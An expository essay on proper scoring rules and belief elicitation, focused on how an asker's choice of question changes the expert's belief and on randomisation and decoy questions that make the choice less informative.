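# Proper scoring rules when the choice of question is itself informative

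## What a proper scoring rule pays for

A scoring rule is a formula for paying or grading someone who states a probability, and it computes a number from that probability and what then happened. Meteorologists use scoring rules to grade weather forecasts, economists use them to pay the subjects of experiments for stating their beliefs, and machine-learning researchers use them as loss functions to train models. The useful rules are proper, meaning that a person who wants the highest expected score does best by reporting exactly what she believes. Glenn Brier published the best-known proper rule in 1950, and the basic mathematics has been well understood since Leonard Savage's work of 1971. The theory is less settled for cases where the person answering can learn something from the choice of question.

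In *the observer effect for belief measurement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Alice asks Bob how likely it is that she has won the lottery. Bob first thinks of one divided by the number of tickets. Then he wonders whether she is asking because she has won, and he raises his answer. Alice is the principal, the person or institution that asks the questions and pays for the answers. Bob is the expert, who can be a person or an AI. The theory assumes that the expert maximises his expected score.

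### Two rules and a calculation

Write x = 1 if the event happens and x = 0 if it does not. The expert believes the event has probability p, reports r, and receives S(r, x). By his own lights he expects to receive

p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0).

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if, whatever p is, no report has a higher expected score than r = p. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. The word "strictly" matters because a flat fee, which pays the same for a lie as for the truth, is also proper.

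The Brier score charges the expert the squared error, (r − x)². His expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The part p(1 − p) does not contain r, so nothing he reports can change it. It is the cost of his own uncertainty, and it peaks at 0.25 when he thinks the event a coin toss. All he controls is (r − p)², which is zero if he reports his belief and positive otherwise. (Conventions vary. Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared errors on "yes" and "no", which doubles everything, and many authors put a minus sign in front so that higher is better.)

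The logarithmic score pays ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not. For an expert who believes 70 per cent, expected payments under the two rules look like this, next to a "linear" rule that simply pays r if the event happens and 1 − r if it does not:

| Report | Brier payment, 1 − (r − x)² | Logarithmic score | Linear payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | −0.611 | 0.58 |
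| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.765 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | −∞ | 0.70 |

The linear rule looks reasonable and is not proper. It pushes anyone who leans towards "yes" all the way to certainty.

Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper, but they penalise errors differently. As MacKay (2025) explains in *Who has the best probabilities?*, the Brier score penalises a small misreport equally wherever the true belief lies, while the logarithmic score penalises it harshly near 0 and 1. Suppose Bob believes a lottery ticket has a one in a thousand chance of winning and reports one in a hundred. This raises his expected Brier penalty by 0.000081, the same amount as reporting 50.9 per cent for a coin toss when he believes 50. Under the logarithmic score, the lottery misreport raises his expected penalty by 0.0067, about forty times as much as the coin-toss misreport. A principal who pays by the Brier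 score therefore gives her expert very little reason to be careful about rare events.

### Why every proper rule comes from a convex function

We can think of a scoring rule as a menu of bets. The economist P. J. Healy's lecture slides in *ExpEcon Methods* start with two bets, one paying $100 if the event happens and the other paying $100 if it does not. The expert's choice shows whether she puts the probability above or below one half. If the menu also offers a sure $75, she will take it whenever her belief lies between 25 and 75 per cent, so the principal can place her belief in one of three ranges. Adding more bets narrows the ranges until she has a different favourite bet for each belief she might hold. Reporting r then means choosing the bet that pays S(r, 1) if the event happens and S(r, 0) if it does not.

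Plot the expected value of any one bet against the belief p and the result is a straight line. An expert with a free choice gets the highest line at her own p, and the upper edge of a family of straight lines is always a convex curve, one that never bends downwards. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, give this as the reason convexity is central to the whole subject. Call the curve G(p). It is what an honest expert with belief p expects to earn. The line for report r touches the curve at r, so it is the tangent there, and its heights at the two ends of the graph are the two payments:

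S(r, x) = G(r) + G′(r)(x − r).

Gneiting and Raftery prove that, leaving aside some technicalities about infinite scores, a rule is proper exactly when it comes from a convex G in this way, and strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, with no straight stretches. (Where the curve has a corner, any supporting line can serve as the tangent.) For the Brier score with its sign reversed, G(p) = −p(1 − p), and the formula gives −(1 − r)² if the event happens and −r² if it doesn't. For the logarithmic score, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The expected score lost by reporting r when you believe p is the gap at p between the curve and the tangent drawn at r.

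As MacKay points out, convexity also means that an expert never loses, on average, by learning more. An expert at 50 per cent has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If she runs a study that will move her to either 75 or 25 per cent, with equal chances, her expected loss falls to 0.1875 either way. The rule therefore pays her 0.0625 for the research as well as paying her for honesty, and she won't run the study if it costs her more than that. A principal who wants the work done may have to scale up the payments.

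Over many questions the average Brier loss splits into parts with different owners. Group the forecasts by the probability reported, and let f be the share of all the events that happened. Then

average loss = f(1 − f) − resolution + reliability.

Resolution is the average squared distance between the overall frequency f and the frequency within each group, so it measures how well the expert separates likely events from unlikely ones. Reliability is the average squared distance between what she reported and how often the events in that group happened, so lower is better. Suppose she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on fifty days, and it rains on forty of them. On another fifty days she says 20 per cent, and it rains on ten. Half of all days are wet, so f(1 − f) is 0.25. Resolution is 0.09 and reliability is 0.005, so her average loss is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.005 = 0.165.

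The quantity f(1 − f) depends on the questions, not on the forecaster. In a town where it rains one day in ten it is 0.09, and a forecaster who knows only the local average would improve her score by nearly two-thirds just by moving there. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments about different events. Forecasters try to correct for this with skill scores, which measure performance relative to a baseline forecast, but Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

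### What has to be true of the expert

All of this depends on four standard assumptions. First, the expert is risk-neutral, so she values an uncertain payment at its expected amount. Second, she has no stake in the event beyond the score. (Experts who care what the principal will do with the answer need separate treatment.) Third, she cannot influence the event. A student who earns a Brier payment for predicting whether she will pass an exam can guarantee herself a perfect score by predicting that she will fail and handing in a blank paper. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) studies beliefs tied to the expert's own choices and examines which questions a researcher can pay for without distorting those choices. Fourth, the set of scored questions is fixed independently of the outcomes and the expert's reports.

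The assumption of risk neutrality has had the most attention. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 75 per cent chance of success. Her payment is 100[1 − (r − x)²], where r is her reported probability and x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. Reporting 75 per cent earns her 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 50 per cent earns her a certain 75, which she prefers if she dislikes risk enough. If she is less risk-averse, she moves her report only part of the way towards 50 per cent. For example, if her utility from an amount z is −e^(−z/100), her best report works out at about 68 per cent.

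A principal who knows the expert's utility function can fix the problem simply by choosing payments whose utilities form a proper score, a method Liu and Saona credit to Fang and colleagues. If the expert values money at its square root, the principal pays the square of the Brier payment. Liu and Saona describe all the proper rules for experts with exponential utility, the kind in the 68 per cent example. Their theorem is much like the ordinary convex-function theorem, but uses a transformed payment.

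An expert's utility function is hard to know, though, and they find that a rule that works for every degree of risk aversion can reveal very little. Leaving aside reports of exactly 0 or 1, such a rule either ignores the report or pays one fixed amount if the outcome the expert called more likely happens and a lower fixed amount if it doesn't. The principal learns little more than whether the expert's belief is above or below one half.

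Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013) fixes the prize and lets the report determine the probability of winning it. In the quadratic version, that probability is 1 − (r − x)². Liu and Saona's analyst would then have an 81.25 per cent chance of the prize if she told the truth and 75 per cent if she said 50. Because she can only win the prize or miss it, her attitude to risk doesn't affect which report is best for her, as long as she prefers a higher chance of winning.

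A risk-neutral expert can also have reason to lie if the principal makes the reward a non-linear function of the score. MacKay warns that a bonus for passing a threshold, or a prize for the winner alone, is such a function and so generally improper. When he was leading his mathematics department's first World Cup forecasting tournament with a few games to go, he submitted more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated, to protect his lead. A player in second place is tempted to exaggerate instead, in the hope of catching up.

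### Do people respond as the theory assumes?

In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) tested the binarized rule, by then the standard in experimental economics, on 299 students. They told each student the chance that the computer had picked a red urn over a blue one, then asked the student to report that chance, so the right answer was known. When students had full information about the payments, 41.5 per cent of reports were false. The rate was 52.8 per cent when the stated chance was not one half, and the errors tended towards the centre. Measured risk aversion did not predict who misreported. When students were not shown the numerical details and were told only that honesty gave them the best chance of winning, 20.6 per cent of reports were false. In another group, which started without the details and saw them gradually through feedback, the rate rose from 22 per cent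 in the first two rounds to 34 per cent in the last two.

The payment table suggests why. A student who knows the chance of red is 80 per cent but reports 70 gives up 5 percentage points of winning probability if the urn is red and gains 15 if it is blue. This is a bad trade because red is four times as likely as blue, but someone looking at the two numbers on a screen may not weigh them by likelihood.

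Researchers disagree about how far this generalises. Healy and Kagel had pairs of subjects agree on a report by text chat, and searched the chats for signs of manipulation. Under the binarized rule, they found a few teams playing with the payment calculator, and only two that settled on a number other than the belief they had stated. Their later online replication, with about 500 American adults, did not reproduce the high rate of misreporting. Among other changes, it had people type a number where Danz and colleagues had used a slider, so the interface may account for a good part of the original effect. However, the online comparison in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, found that the binarized rule led to larger errors than asking people for their beliefs without paying for accuracy.

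In preliminary results from Healy's slides, most people told the truth even under the linear rule, which is improper because it rewards exaggeration. Of more than thirty subjects, one mentioned in the chat that extreme reports would earn more, and the partner dismissed the idea. It is hard to credit a proper rule for honesty that people also show under an improper one. But Healy also cites an older experiment by Nelson and Bessler in which reports under a linear and a proper rule matched in the early rounds and diverged later, which is what one would expect if people need practice to find the exploit. I would not rely on an expert, human or AI, to be honest by default after many rounds of practice at maximising its score.

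### The fixed set of questions

All of these repairs still assume that the set of scored questions is fixed. Gneiting and Raftery mention this assumption in passing, when they rank forecasters by average score "over a fixed set of forecast situations". It is harmless for a weather service, which has to issue a forecast every morning whatever the weather, but it fails easily elsewhere. Suppose a principal pays 1 − (r − x)² for forecasts of at least 50 per cent and ignores the rest. An expert who believes the probability is 40 per cent earns nothing by reporting 40 and 0.75 by reporting 50, so the scheme rewards a false report even though its formula is still the Brier score.

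Alice's question also breaks the assumption, because whether she asks may depend on whether she has won. The p in every formula above is the expert's belief when he reports, which takes into account everything he has noticed, including the fact that she asked. Under a strictly proper rule, Bob maximizes his expected payment by reporting that belief. If Alice wanted the belief he held before she asked, she is paying for the wrong one.

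## Working out what the question reveals

An auditor asks an expert how likely it is that one of her company's suppliers has committed fraud. Before she asked, he would have said 2 per cent, the usual rate among suppliers of that kind. This is his question-independent belief, P(E), where E is the event that the supplier has committed fraud. Once he takes her asking into account, his belief given the question, P(E | asked), may be much higher. The auditor needs to know which of the two beliefs she wants and how much they differ.

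### The evidence in a question

The gap depends on her asking policy, the probability that she asks the question in each possible state of the world. Suppose she asks with probability 0.6 if there is fraud, because fraud tends to leave traces that she notices, and with probability 0.03 if there is none. Bayes' rule gives

P(E | asked) = P(E)·P(asked | E) / P(asked),

and the same formula holds with "not E" in place of E. Dividing one by the other removes P(asked):

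P(E | asked) / P(not E | asked) = [P(E) / P(not E)] × [P(asked | E) / P(asked | not E)].

The expert's prior odds are 2 to 98, or 0.0204. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, here 0.6/0.03 = 20. His new odds are therefore 0.408, a probability of 29 per cent.

Of 10,000 such suppliers, 200 are fraudulent, and the auditor asks about 120 of them. She also asks about 294 of the 9,800 honest ones, so 29 per cent of her 414 questions are about fraudulent suppliers. Her not asking is also informative, because only 80 of the 9,586 suppliers she doesn't ask about, or 0.8 per cent, are fraudulent.

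A strictly proper rule rewards the expert for reporting 29 per cent. His expected Brier loss is 0.206 if he does, and 0.279 if he reports 2 per cent. The difference of 0.073 is the square of the distance between the two beliefs, and it is what he would expect to lose by reporting 77 per cent for a coin toss he believes is fair. He doesn't have to think about the auditor's motives to arrive at 29 per cent. An expert who sees how his past questions turned out, or an AI trained on them, will learn that about three in ten were frauds.

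Philosophers have reached a similar conclusion about accuracy in general. Greaves and Wallace argue that someone who learns a proposition maximises her expected accuracy by conditioning on it. Schoenfield's *Conditionalization Does Not Maximize Expected Accuracy* (2017) shows that their result covers only a restricted range of cases. In general, the most accurate policy on learning P is to condition on having learned P, which for the expert means conditioning on the fact that the auditor asked.

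Only the ratio of the two probabilities of asking affects how much the question shifts the expert's belief. An auditor who asked a tenth as often in both cases, with probabilities 0.06 and 0.003, would shift it just as much. The table gives the expert's belief after being asked the question for several ratios.

| Belief before the question | Ratio 1/2 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 29% |
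| 20% | 11% | 33% | 83% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 95% |

A ratio below 1 could arise if the auditor mostly sends routine questions about suppliers she has already cleared.

The probabilities in the ratio are the expert's own, given everything else he knows. Suppose the auditor asks only because a supplier's accounts are late. If the expert has already seen that the accounts are late, he learns nothing from her question, so his ratio is 1. If he multiplied his odds by 20 again, he would count the late accounts twice.

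### Answers that add up to more than one

The gap causes further trouble for a principal who asks for a whole probability distribution one outcome at a time. This is the main argument of *the observer effect for belief measurement*, the forum post in which Alice asks Bob about the lottery.

For example, ten players hold one ticket each, and one of them has won. They walk past Bob's desk in turn. The winner always stops to ask about her chances, and a loser stops one time in ten. In this case, all ten stop. Bob tells the first player 53 per cent, because asking makes her ten times as likely to be the winner as any of the nine still to come. The second player gets 36 per cent and the third 27. The last gets 10 per cent, because everyone has now asked and asking no longer distinguishes her from the others. Each answer was right given what Bob knew at the time, and the ten answers add up to 218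 per cent.

According to the post, the probabilities of exclusive outcomes have to add up to 1 only when they rest on the same evidence, and Bob had different evidence each time he answered. Renormalising his answers, by dividing each one by the total, would give the first player 24 per cent and the last less than 5, although their tickets were equally good. He could average his answers over every order in which the players might have come, but for ten players there are 3.6 million orders.

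Wiping Bob's memory between questions removes the effect of order. Every player then gets 53 per cent, and renormalising gives each of them the correct 10 per cent. According to the post, this works for symmetrical cases but will probably fail where the questions carry different amounts of evidence. Unequal starting beliefs are also enough to make it fail. Suppose exactly one of three suppliers forged an invoice, and the expert's beliefs about them are 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The auditor is twenty times as likely to ask about a supplier if it is the forger. If the expert's memory is wiped between questions, he answers 95, 90 and 83 per cent. Renormalised, these become 36, 33 and 31 per cent, and most of what he knew about the differences between the suppliers is lost.

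Alice could also tell Bob that she is only probing and that he should not read anything into her question. According to the post, this may shrink his update but won't remove it, because she might well say the same thing if she had won.

### Monty Hall and the jailer

Statisticians have studied a closely related problem for decades, mostly in cases where people are told something rather than asked. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and offers her a switch to door 2. His choice of door is evidence too, so she can't just rule out door 3 and assume the other two are equally likely. He had to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, but if it is behind door 1, he could have opened either of the others and would open door 3 with some probability q. The chance that her own door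 hides the car is therefore q/(1 + q). This is one third if he chooses by tossing a coin and can't exceed one half, so switching never lowers her chance of winning.

In the three-prisoners puzzle, two of the prisoners a, b and c will be executed. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die. The jailer says "b", and prisoner a reasons that his own risk has fallen from two thirds to one half. The same reasoning would have applied if the jailer had said "c", so prisoner a could have lowered his estimate to one half without asking.

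In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern trace both mistakes to the person's choice of which space to condition in. The naive space lists only the possible states of the world, which for the prisoners are the three possible survivors. The sophisticated space lists each state together with what the jailer says in it. Conditioning in the sophisticated space gives the right answer, but it requires knowing the jailer's protocol, which the puzzle doesn't specify. In harder cases, a person may not even be able to list everything someone else might have said.

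Conditioning in the naive space is correct exactly when a condition called coarsening at random holds. This condition requires that, for each fact the speaker might report, the probability of reporting it is the same in every state in which it is true. Statisticians developed it for problems of missing data.

Grünwald and Halpern find that coarsening at random often cannot hold. In the jailer's case, he has to say "b" if c is the survivor. Coarsening at random would then require him always to say "b" when a is the survivor too. He would then say "c" only when b is the survivor, so hearing "c" would tell a that he will certainly die. No protocol therefore makes the naive answer right for both replies. The same argument works whenever a speaker has two possible things to say, unless it is certain that both are true or certain that they are not both true. The condition is guaranteed only when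 the possible reports are mutually exclusive. In other cases, it can depend on how the speaker chooses. For example, if exactly two of three facts are true, and any pair is possible, the condition holds only if the speaker is equally likely to report either true one.

### From being told to being asked

Unlike a fact, a question doesn't rule out any states of the world. Alice can ask about her ticket whether or not it has won. Bob can learn only from her choice to ask, so in the naive space he learns nothing and his belief should stay the same.

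Grünwald and Halpern discuss a case of the same form, a drug trial in which some patients drop out before the final measurement. For those patients the researcher learns only that the effect of the drug took one of its possible values, which she knew already. Coarsening at random then requires that dropping out is independent of the effect. Replace dropping out with being asked, and we have the condition for an uninformative choice of question:

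P(asked | E) = P(asked | not E), given what the expert knows.

If the question is equally likely to be asked whether or not E is true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and P(E | asked) equals P(E). The jailer can't meet his version of this condition, but a principal can always meet hers by choosing her questions at random.

The condition applies to one event at a time. Suppose the auditor asks about fraud at every supplier her company plans to buy, and fraud has no bearing on those plans. Her question doesn't change the expert's probability of fraud, but he may learn from it that a purchase is coming. If she then asks him to forecast the supplier's share price, he will use that information. Her question leaves all his beliefs unchanged only if she is equally likely to ask it in every state he considers possible.

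### When the expert doesn't know the policy

If the expert is unsure of the asking policy, the Bayesian method is to average over the policies the auditor might have. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that she selects suppliers as before or that she is asking about every supplier on a list. The chance of her asking is then 0.8 if there is fraud and 0.515 if there is not. The ratio is only 1.55, so his belief in fraud rises from 2 to 3.1 per cent. The rise is small because she is far more likely to ask about any one supplier when she surveys the whole list than when she selects suppliers, so the question is strong evidence of a survey.

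An expert may have no idea what probabilities to give the policies. *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) proposes treating the problem as a game against an opponent who chooses what to reveal to make prediction as hard as possible. Its first example is a fair die. You hear that the result lies in {1, 2, 3, 4}, and you know that the only other possible message was {3, 4, 5, 6}. Naive conditioning gives each of the four numbers a probability of one quarter. Under the logarithmic score, the best worst-case prediction is one third each for 1 and 2, and one sixth each for 3 and 4. This prediction hedges against both a speaker who always sends the first message on a 3 or 4 and one who always sends the second.

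In this solution, a 3 has probability one sixth whichever message arrives. Van Ommen and colleagues call the general condition reverse coarsening at random, because it swaps the roles of states and messages in the original condition. For some sets of messages, including Monty Hall's, the same prediction is optimal under many scoring rules, but for others the Brier and logarithmic scores lead to different predictions.

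For the auditor's question, the worst-case answer depends heavily on what the principal scores. If she scores a forecast for every supplier, including those she never asks about, the expert's safest report is 2 per cent throughout, which makes his expected loss the same whatever her policy. If she judges him by his average loss per question asked, a hostile auditor with inside knowledge could make sure that half of the suppliers she asks about are frauds, so his safest report is 50 per cent, whatever he believed beforehand. Van Ommen and colleagues acknowledge that such opponents are rare in practice. An expert who has any reasonable idea of why people ask him things should use that idea instead of assuming the worst.

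### Do people make these inferences?

An experiment by Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, comes close to testing the likelihood ratio directly. Students heard recordings of an interview in which the questions probed either for extroversion, for instance by asking how the respondent would liven up a party, or for introversion. Some students heard only the questions. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the respondent's extroversion at an average of 5.05 after the extrovert questions and 3.74 after the introvert ones. Others heard the same questions after learning that the interviewer had never met the respondent and had drawn the questions from a fishbowl. Their average ratings were 4.10 and 4.12. Each of these groups had only 16 to 19 students, so the averages are rough, but the pattern is what the formula predicts when the questions are drawn at random and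 the ratio is therefore 1.

Knowing about the fishbowl kept students from being swayed by the questions only if they hadn't heard any answers. Students who also heard the respondent's answers still rated her 4.76 or 3.81, depending on the questions, even when they knew about the fishbowl. The questions had shaped her answers, and the students did not allow for this.

People also infer what an asker had in mind. When someone asks why Sally opened the window, a helpful answer depends on what the asker thought she might have done instead. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) gave short stories of this kind to four groups of about 50 people. One group chose the alternative they thought the asker had in mind. Their choices correlated at 0.82 with what a second group, who knew what Sally did, thought could have happened instead, and at 0.58 with what a third group, who did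 not know, expected to happen next. The link between such judgements and the chosen alternative was weaker in four language models. Judgements of what could have happened instead explained 67 per cent of the variation in people's choices, compared with 37 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 3 per cent for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

People do much worse when the evidence lies in what they have not seen. In an experiment in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke 2020), a computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and subjects earned money by estimating the average. Each subject saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding others to make three if there were fewer. Subjects knew this rule and had passed a test on it. A subject who had guessed "high" could therefore work out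 that each missing number was below 100, and so 70 on average.

In one task the visible numbers were 150, 110, 150 and 110. Their average is 130, but the two missing numbers were both 70, so the correct estimate was 110. The 38 subjects in a control group, who saw a 70 in place of each missing number, gave a median estimate of 110. The 74 subjects who had to infer the missing numbers gave a median of 120. On a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the average of the visible numbers, selection moved estimates by 0.4 to 0.6 across all eight tasks. However, 87 per cent of the subjects with a stable method made either the full correction or none.

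Feedback on earlier rounds didn't help, but an on-screen reminder to think about the unseen numbers cut the error by about half. Enke concludes that many people never thought of them. Making the arithmetic easier also reduced the error, even when the unseen numbers were no easier to work out.

López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, found no such neglect in a simpler task. Their subjects guessed whether 10, 40 or 60 per cent of the balls in an urn were red. The computer drew five balls at a time, showed every red one, and showed each blue one with probability 0.1. Each version of the task had 62 subjects. When subjects knew the rule, they guessed that 60 per cent were red in 31.3 per cent of cases, close to the true frequency of one third. They made that guess in 53.1 per cent of cases when they knew only that some draws were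 hidden, and in 56.6 per cent when they had no warning. Subjects were equally confident whether or not they knew the rule.

Enke's subjects also knew the rule, so knowing it isn't sufficient. The results may differ because the urn task required much less calculation, which would fit his finding about easier arithmetic. None of these experiments paid people to report a probability when the asker's choice of question was itself informative, but together they suggest that experts will often infer something from a question they are asked and will seldom think about the questions that nobody asked.

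### When the principal wants the update

When an asker knows something, her choice of question is evidence, and an expert who ignored it would often be wrong. Swann and colleagues call the assumption that questions have some basis quite reasonable, and probably accurate most of the time. If a board of directors will see only the expert's number, 29 per cent serves it better than 2 per cent, because 29 per cent of the suppliers the auditor asks about are frauds.

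The auditor already knows why she asked. If she treats the expert's 29 per cent as an independent opinion and combines it with her own evidence, which multiplies the odds by 20, she arrives at 89 per cent, but this counts her suspicion twice. She needs his question-independent belief, which she can then combine with her evidence.

A similar requirement applies when a machine chooses the questions. *BED-LLM* (2025) describes a method in which a language model picks each question by how much information the answer is expected to provide about an unknown quantity. The method is valid only if the model's current belief about that quantity does not depend on the candidate question. Computing the belief by averaging over imagined answers to that question generally violates this requirement. The belief then shifts only because of how the program calculates it, since no asker's motives are involved.

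A principal who wants P(E) but receives P(E | asked) can try to undo the update by dividing the reported odds by the likelihood ratio. The auditor would divide 0.408 by 20 and recover the 2 per cent. But she needs the ratio the expert used, which may not match her actual policy. If he thought she was only five times as likely to ask about a fraud, he would report 9 per cent, and dividing the odds by 20 would give her 0.5 per cent. Listeners can attribute different purposes to the same question. In an exploratory study of 35 people in *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (2025), 35 per cent of the goals that participants suggested for a questioner were about getting the thing she had mentioned, and 42 per cent were about some more specific aspect of the situation. Asking the expert for his earlier belief doesn't solve the problem if his pay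 still depends on whether there was fraud, because he expects to earn most by reporting 29 per cent. The auditor can do more by changing how she picks her questions, so that he can infer less from them.

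## Choosing questions so that the choice reveals little

The auditor's choice of question raised the expert's probability of fraud from 2 to 29 per cent because she was twenty times as likely to ask about a fraudulent supplier as about an honest one. She can bring that ratio closer to 1 by giving up some of her freedom to choose. There are several ways to do this, which differ in what she loses and in what the expert has to take on trust.

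### Lists, draws and full surveys

She could fix the list of questions before she learns anything about the suppliers. A company rule might require a fraud estimate for every supplier whose contract is up for renewal, or a law might require one for every supplier above a certain size. An expert who knows the rule, and knows that the contract is up for renewal, learns nothing about fraud from the question. But the list may leave out the one supplier she is worried about and include hundreds she has no interest in. The expert must also believe that she never asks about any other supplier. If she makes exceptions, he will probably learn more from them than he did from her questions before the rule, because she would make one only if she had a strong suspicion.

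She could also draw names at random in front of witnesses. If she draws 100 of her 10,000 suppliers, her choice of questions reveals nothing about fraud, but any one supplier has only a 1 per cent chance of being drawn. This suits a principal who wants to estimate the overall rate of fraud or check how good the expert is, but it hardly helps one who has a particular supplier in mind. The method works only if the expert believes that she accepted the first draw rather than redrawing until a name she wanted came up.

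Asking about all 10,000 suppliers gets her the answer she wants, but it is far too much work for most human experts, though it may be practical with an AI. The expert also needs to know before answering that she will ask about everyone. Bob would have told each of the ten lottery players 10 per cent if he had known from the start that all of them would stop at his desk. Asking about everyone hides only which supplier interests her. If she has never surveyed her suppliers for fraud before, the expert may infer that something has made her worry about all of them, and raise all 10,000 probabilities.

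### Hiding the real question among decoys

Decoy questions, which the principal picks at random to make her real question stand out less, seem like an easier solution. If she mixes her real question with a thousand decoys, any question on the list has a 99.9 per cent chance of being a decoy, so seemingly the expert should hardly react to it.

Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and one winner. The asker names the winning ticket half the time and a random ticket otherwise, so without decoys the expert's belief that the named ticket has won is about 0.5. If she adds 1,000 other random tickets as decoys and shuffles the list, the winner is there half the time because she meant to ask about it, and otherwise has about one chance in a thousand of being there by luck. The list therefore contains the winner with probability 0.5005. The expert can't tell the 1,001 tickets apart, so he gives each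 a probability of 0.5005/1,001, or about 0.0005. This is a thousand times lower than his belief without decoys, but still 500 times the prior of one in a million.

For a list of m tickets out of n, the same reasoning gives 1/(2m) + 1/(2n).

| Tickets on the list | Share of decoys | Belief that a listed ticket won | Multiple of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 in 2 | 500,000 |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 1 in 2,000 | 500 |
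| 10,000 | 99.99% | 1 in 19,800 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 99.999% | 1 in 182,000 | 5.5 |
| 500,000 | 99.9998% | 1 in 667,000 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

To bring the belief within a tenth of the prior, she would have to ask about more than 830,000 tickets.

The figure of 99.9 per cent is correct but misleading. There is still a 0.1 per cent chance that the question is the real one, in which case the ticket has won with probability 0.5. That chance alone adds 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 to the expert's probability that the ticket has won, which is 500 times the prior of 0.000001.

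What matters is how likely this particular ticket was to appear as a decoy. A losing ticket had about a 0.1 per cent chance of getting onto the list, nearly all of it from the decoy draw. The winner had a 50 per cent chance, and dividing one by the other gives the factor of 500. More generally, let d be the chance that a given question comes up as a decoy. Let a be the chance that the principal asks it for real if the event is true, and b the chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then

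[d + (1 − d)a] / [d + (1 − d)b].

The share of decoys doesn't appear in this formula. Decoys work well when the pool of possible questions is small enough for d to be large. For the auditor, a is 0.6 and b is 0.03. If she sets d at 0.1, giving every other supplier a one-in-ten chance of being a decoy, she adds about 960 questions to her usual 414. Only 70 per cent of her questions are then decoys, but the ratio falls from 20 to 5 and the expert's belief falls from 29 to 9.3 per cent. Raising d to 0.5 takes about 4,800 decoys and lowers his belief to 3.1 per cent, and raising it to 0.9 takes about 8,600 and lowers his belief to 2.1 per cent.

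### Could cleverer decoys do better?

Cryptographers have worked on much the same problem. A client wants to fetch a record from a server without revealing which one, so it requests some other records as well. Patel, Persiano and Yeo (2019), in *What Storage Access Privacy is Achievable with Small Overhead?*, measure privacy by a cap on the likelihood ratio, or how much more likely any sequence of requests can be when the client wants one record than when it wants another.

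Their argument also applies to the lottery. Suppose the asker wants the winner on her list at least half the time, and wants each ticket to be at most R times as likely to appear when it has won as when another ticket has. Every losing ticket must then appear with probability at least 0.5/R. There are 999,999 losing tickets, so the list must contain at least about 500,000/R tickets on average, which is 1,000 if R is 500. The random decoys in the example were therefore about as good as any decoys could be.

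Always including the winner is worse, because the expert then knows that every ticket left off the list has lost. Patel and colleagues describe a tempting scheme with this flaw. The client always requests the record it wants, and requests each of the other n − 1 records with probability 1/n. This takes only about two requests on average, but the server can rule out every record the client didn't request, which is almost the whole database. *Lower-Cost ϵ-Private Information Retrieval* (Toledo, Danezis and Goldberg, 2016) finds the same weakness in proposed schemes for hiding web searches and location queries among dummy ones. Such a scheme meets the paper's standard only if the client requests every record. In the lottery, the asker deliberately includes the winner only half the time, so a ticket left off the list keeps half its prior probability however many decoys she uses. A principal who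 may ask more questions later should therefore sometimes leave out the one she most wants to ask.

She might also send her questions through a broker who pools them with other companies' questions and hides who asked what. Toledo and colleagues show that anonymity alone fails, however many users there are, if the observer can predict what everyone else will ask, because the observer can then pick out the unusual request. Pooling helps the auditor only if other companies would have asked about the same supplier for reasons unrelated to fraud, so that their questions act as decoys for hers.

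### Paying for one answer drawn at random

Decoys are useless if the expert expects to earn money only on the real question. His reports on the decoys then can't affect his pay, so for each ticket he gives the answer that would be best if it were the real one. In the lottery this is 50 per cent for all 1,001 tickets. The principal has to treat the decoys the same way as the real question, so she must be ready to find out how they turned out. This is easy for lottery tickets, but the auditor would have to investigate about 960 more suppliers.

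She can avoid most of that work by collecting all the answers, drawing one at random, and investigating and paying for only that one. Experimental economists often pay their subjects this way. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy proved in 2018 that this method gives subjects reason to answer every question as if it were the only one, provided that their preferences respect dominance. This means that subjects prefer one set of answers to another if it would leave them at least as well off whichever question is drawn, and better off for at least one question. If the experimenter assumes nothing else about preferences, random selection is essentially the only method that works in general.

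Dominance is a much weaker assumption than risk neutrality. An expert who dislikes risk and earns the sum of all his scores can use one answer to hedge another, which he can't do if only one answer will count. But experimenters have sometimes found that people choose differently when one of several choices will count than when they face a single choice, so dominance isn't always a safe assumption.

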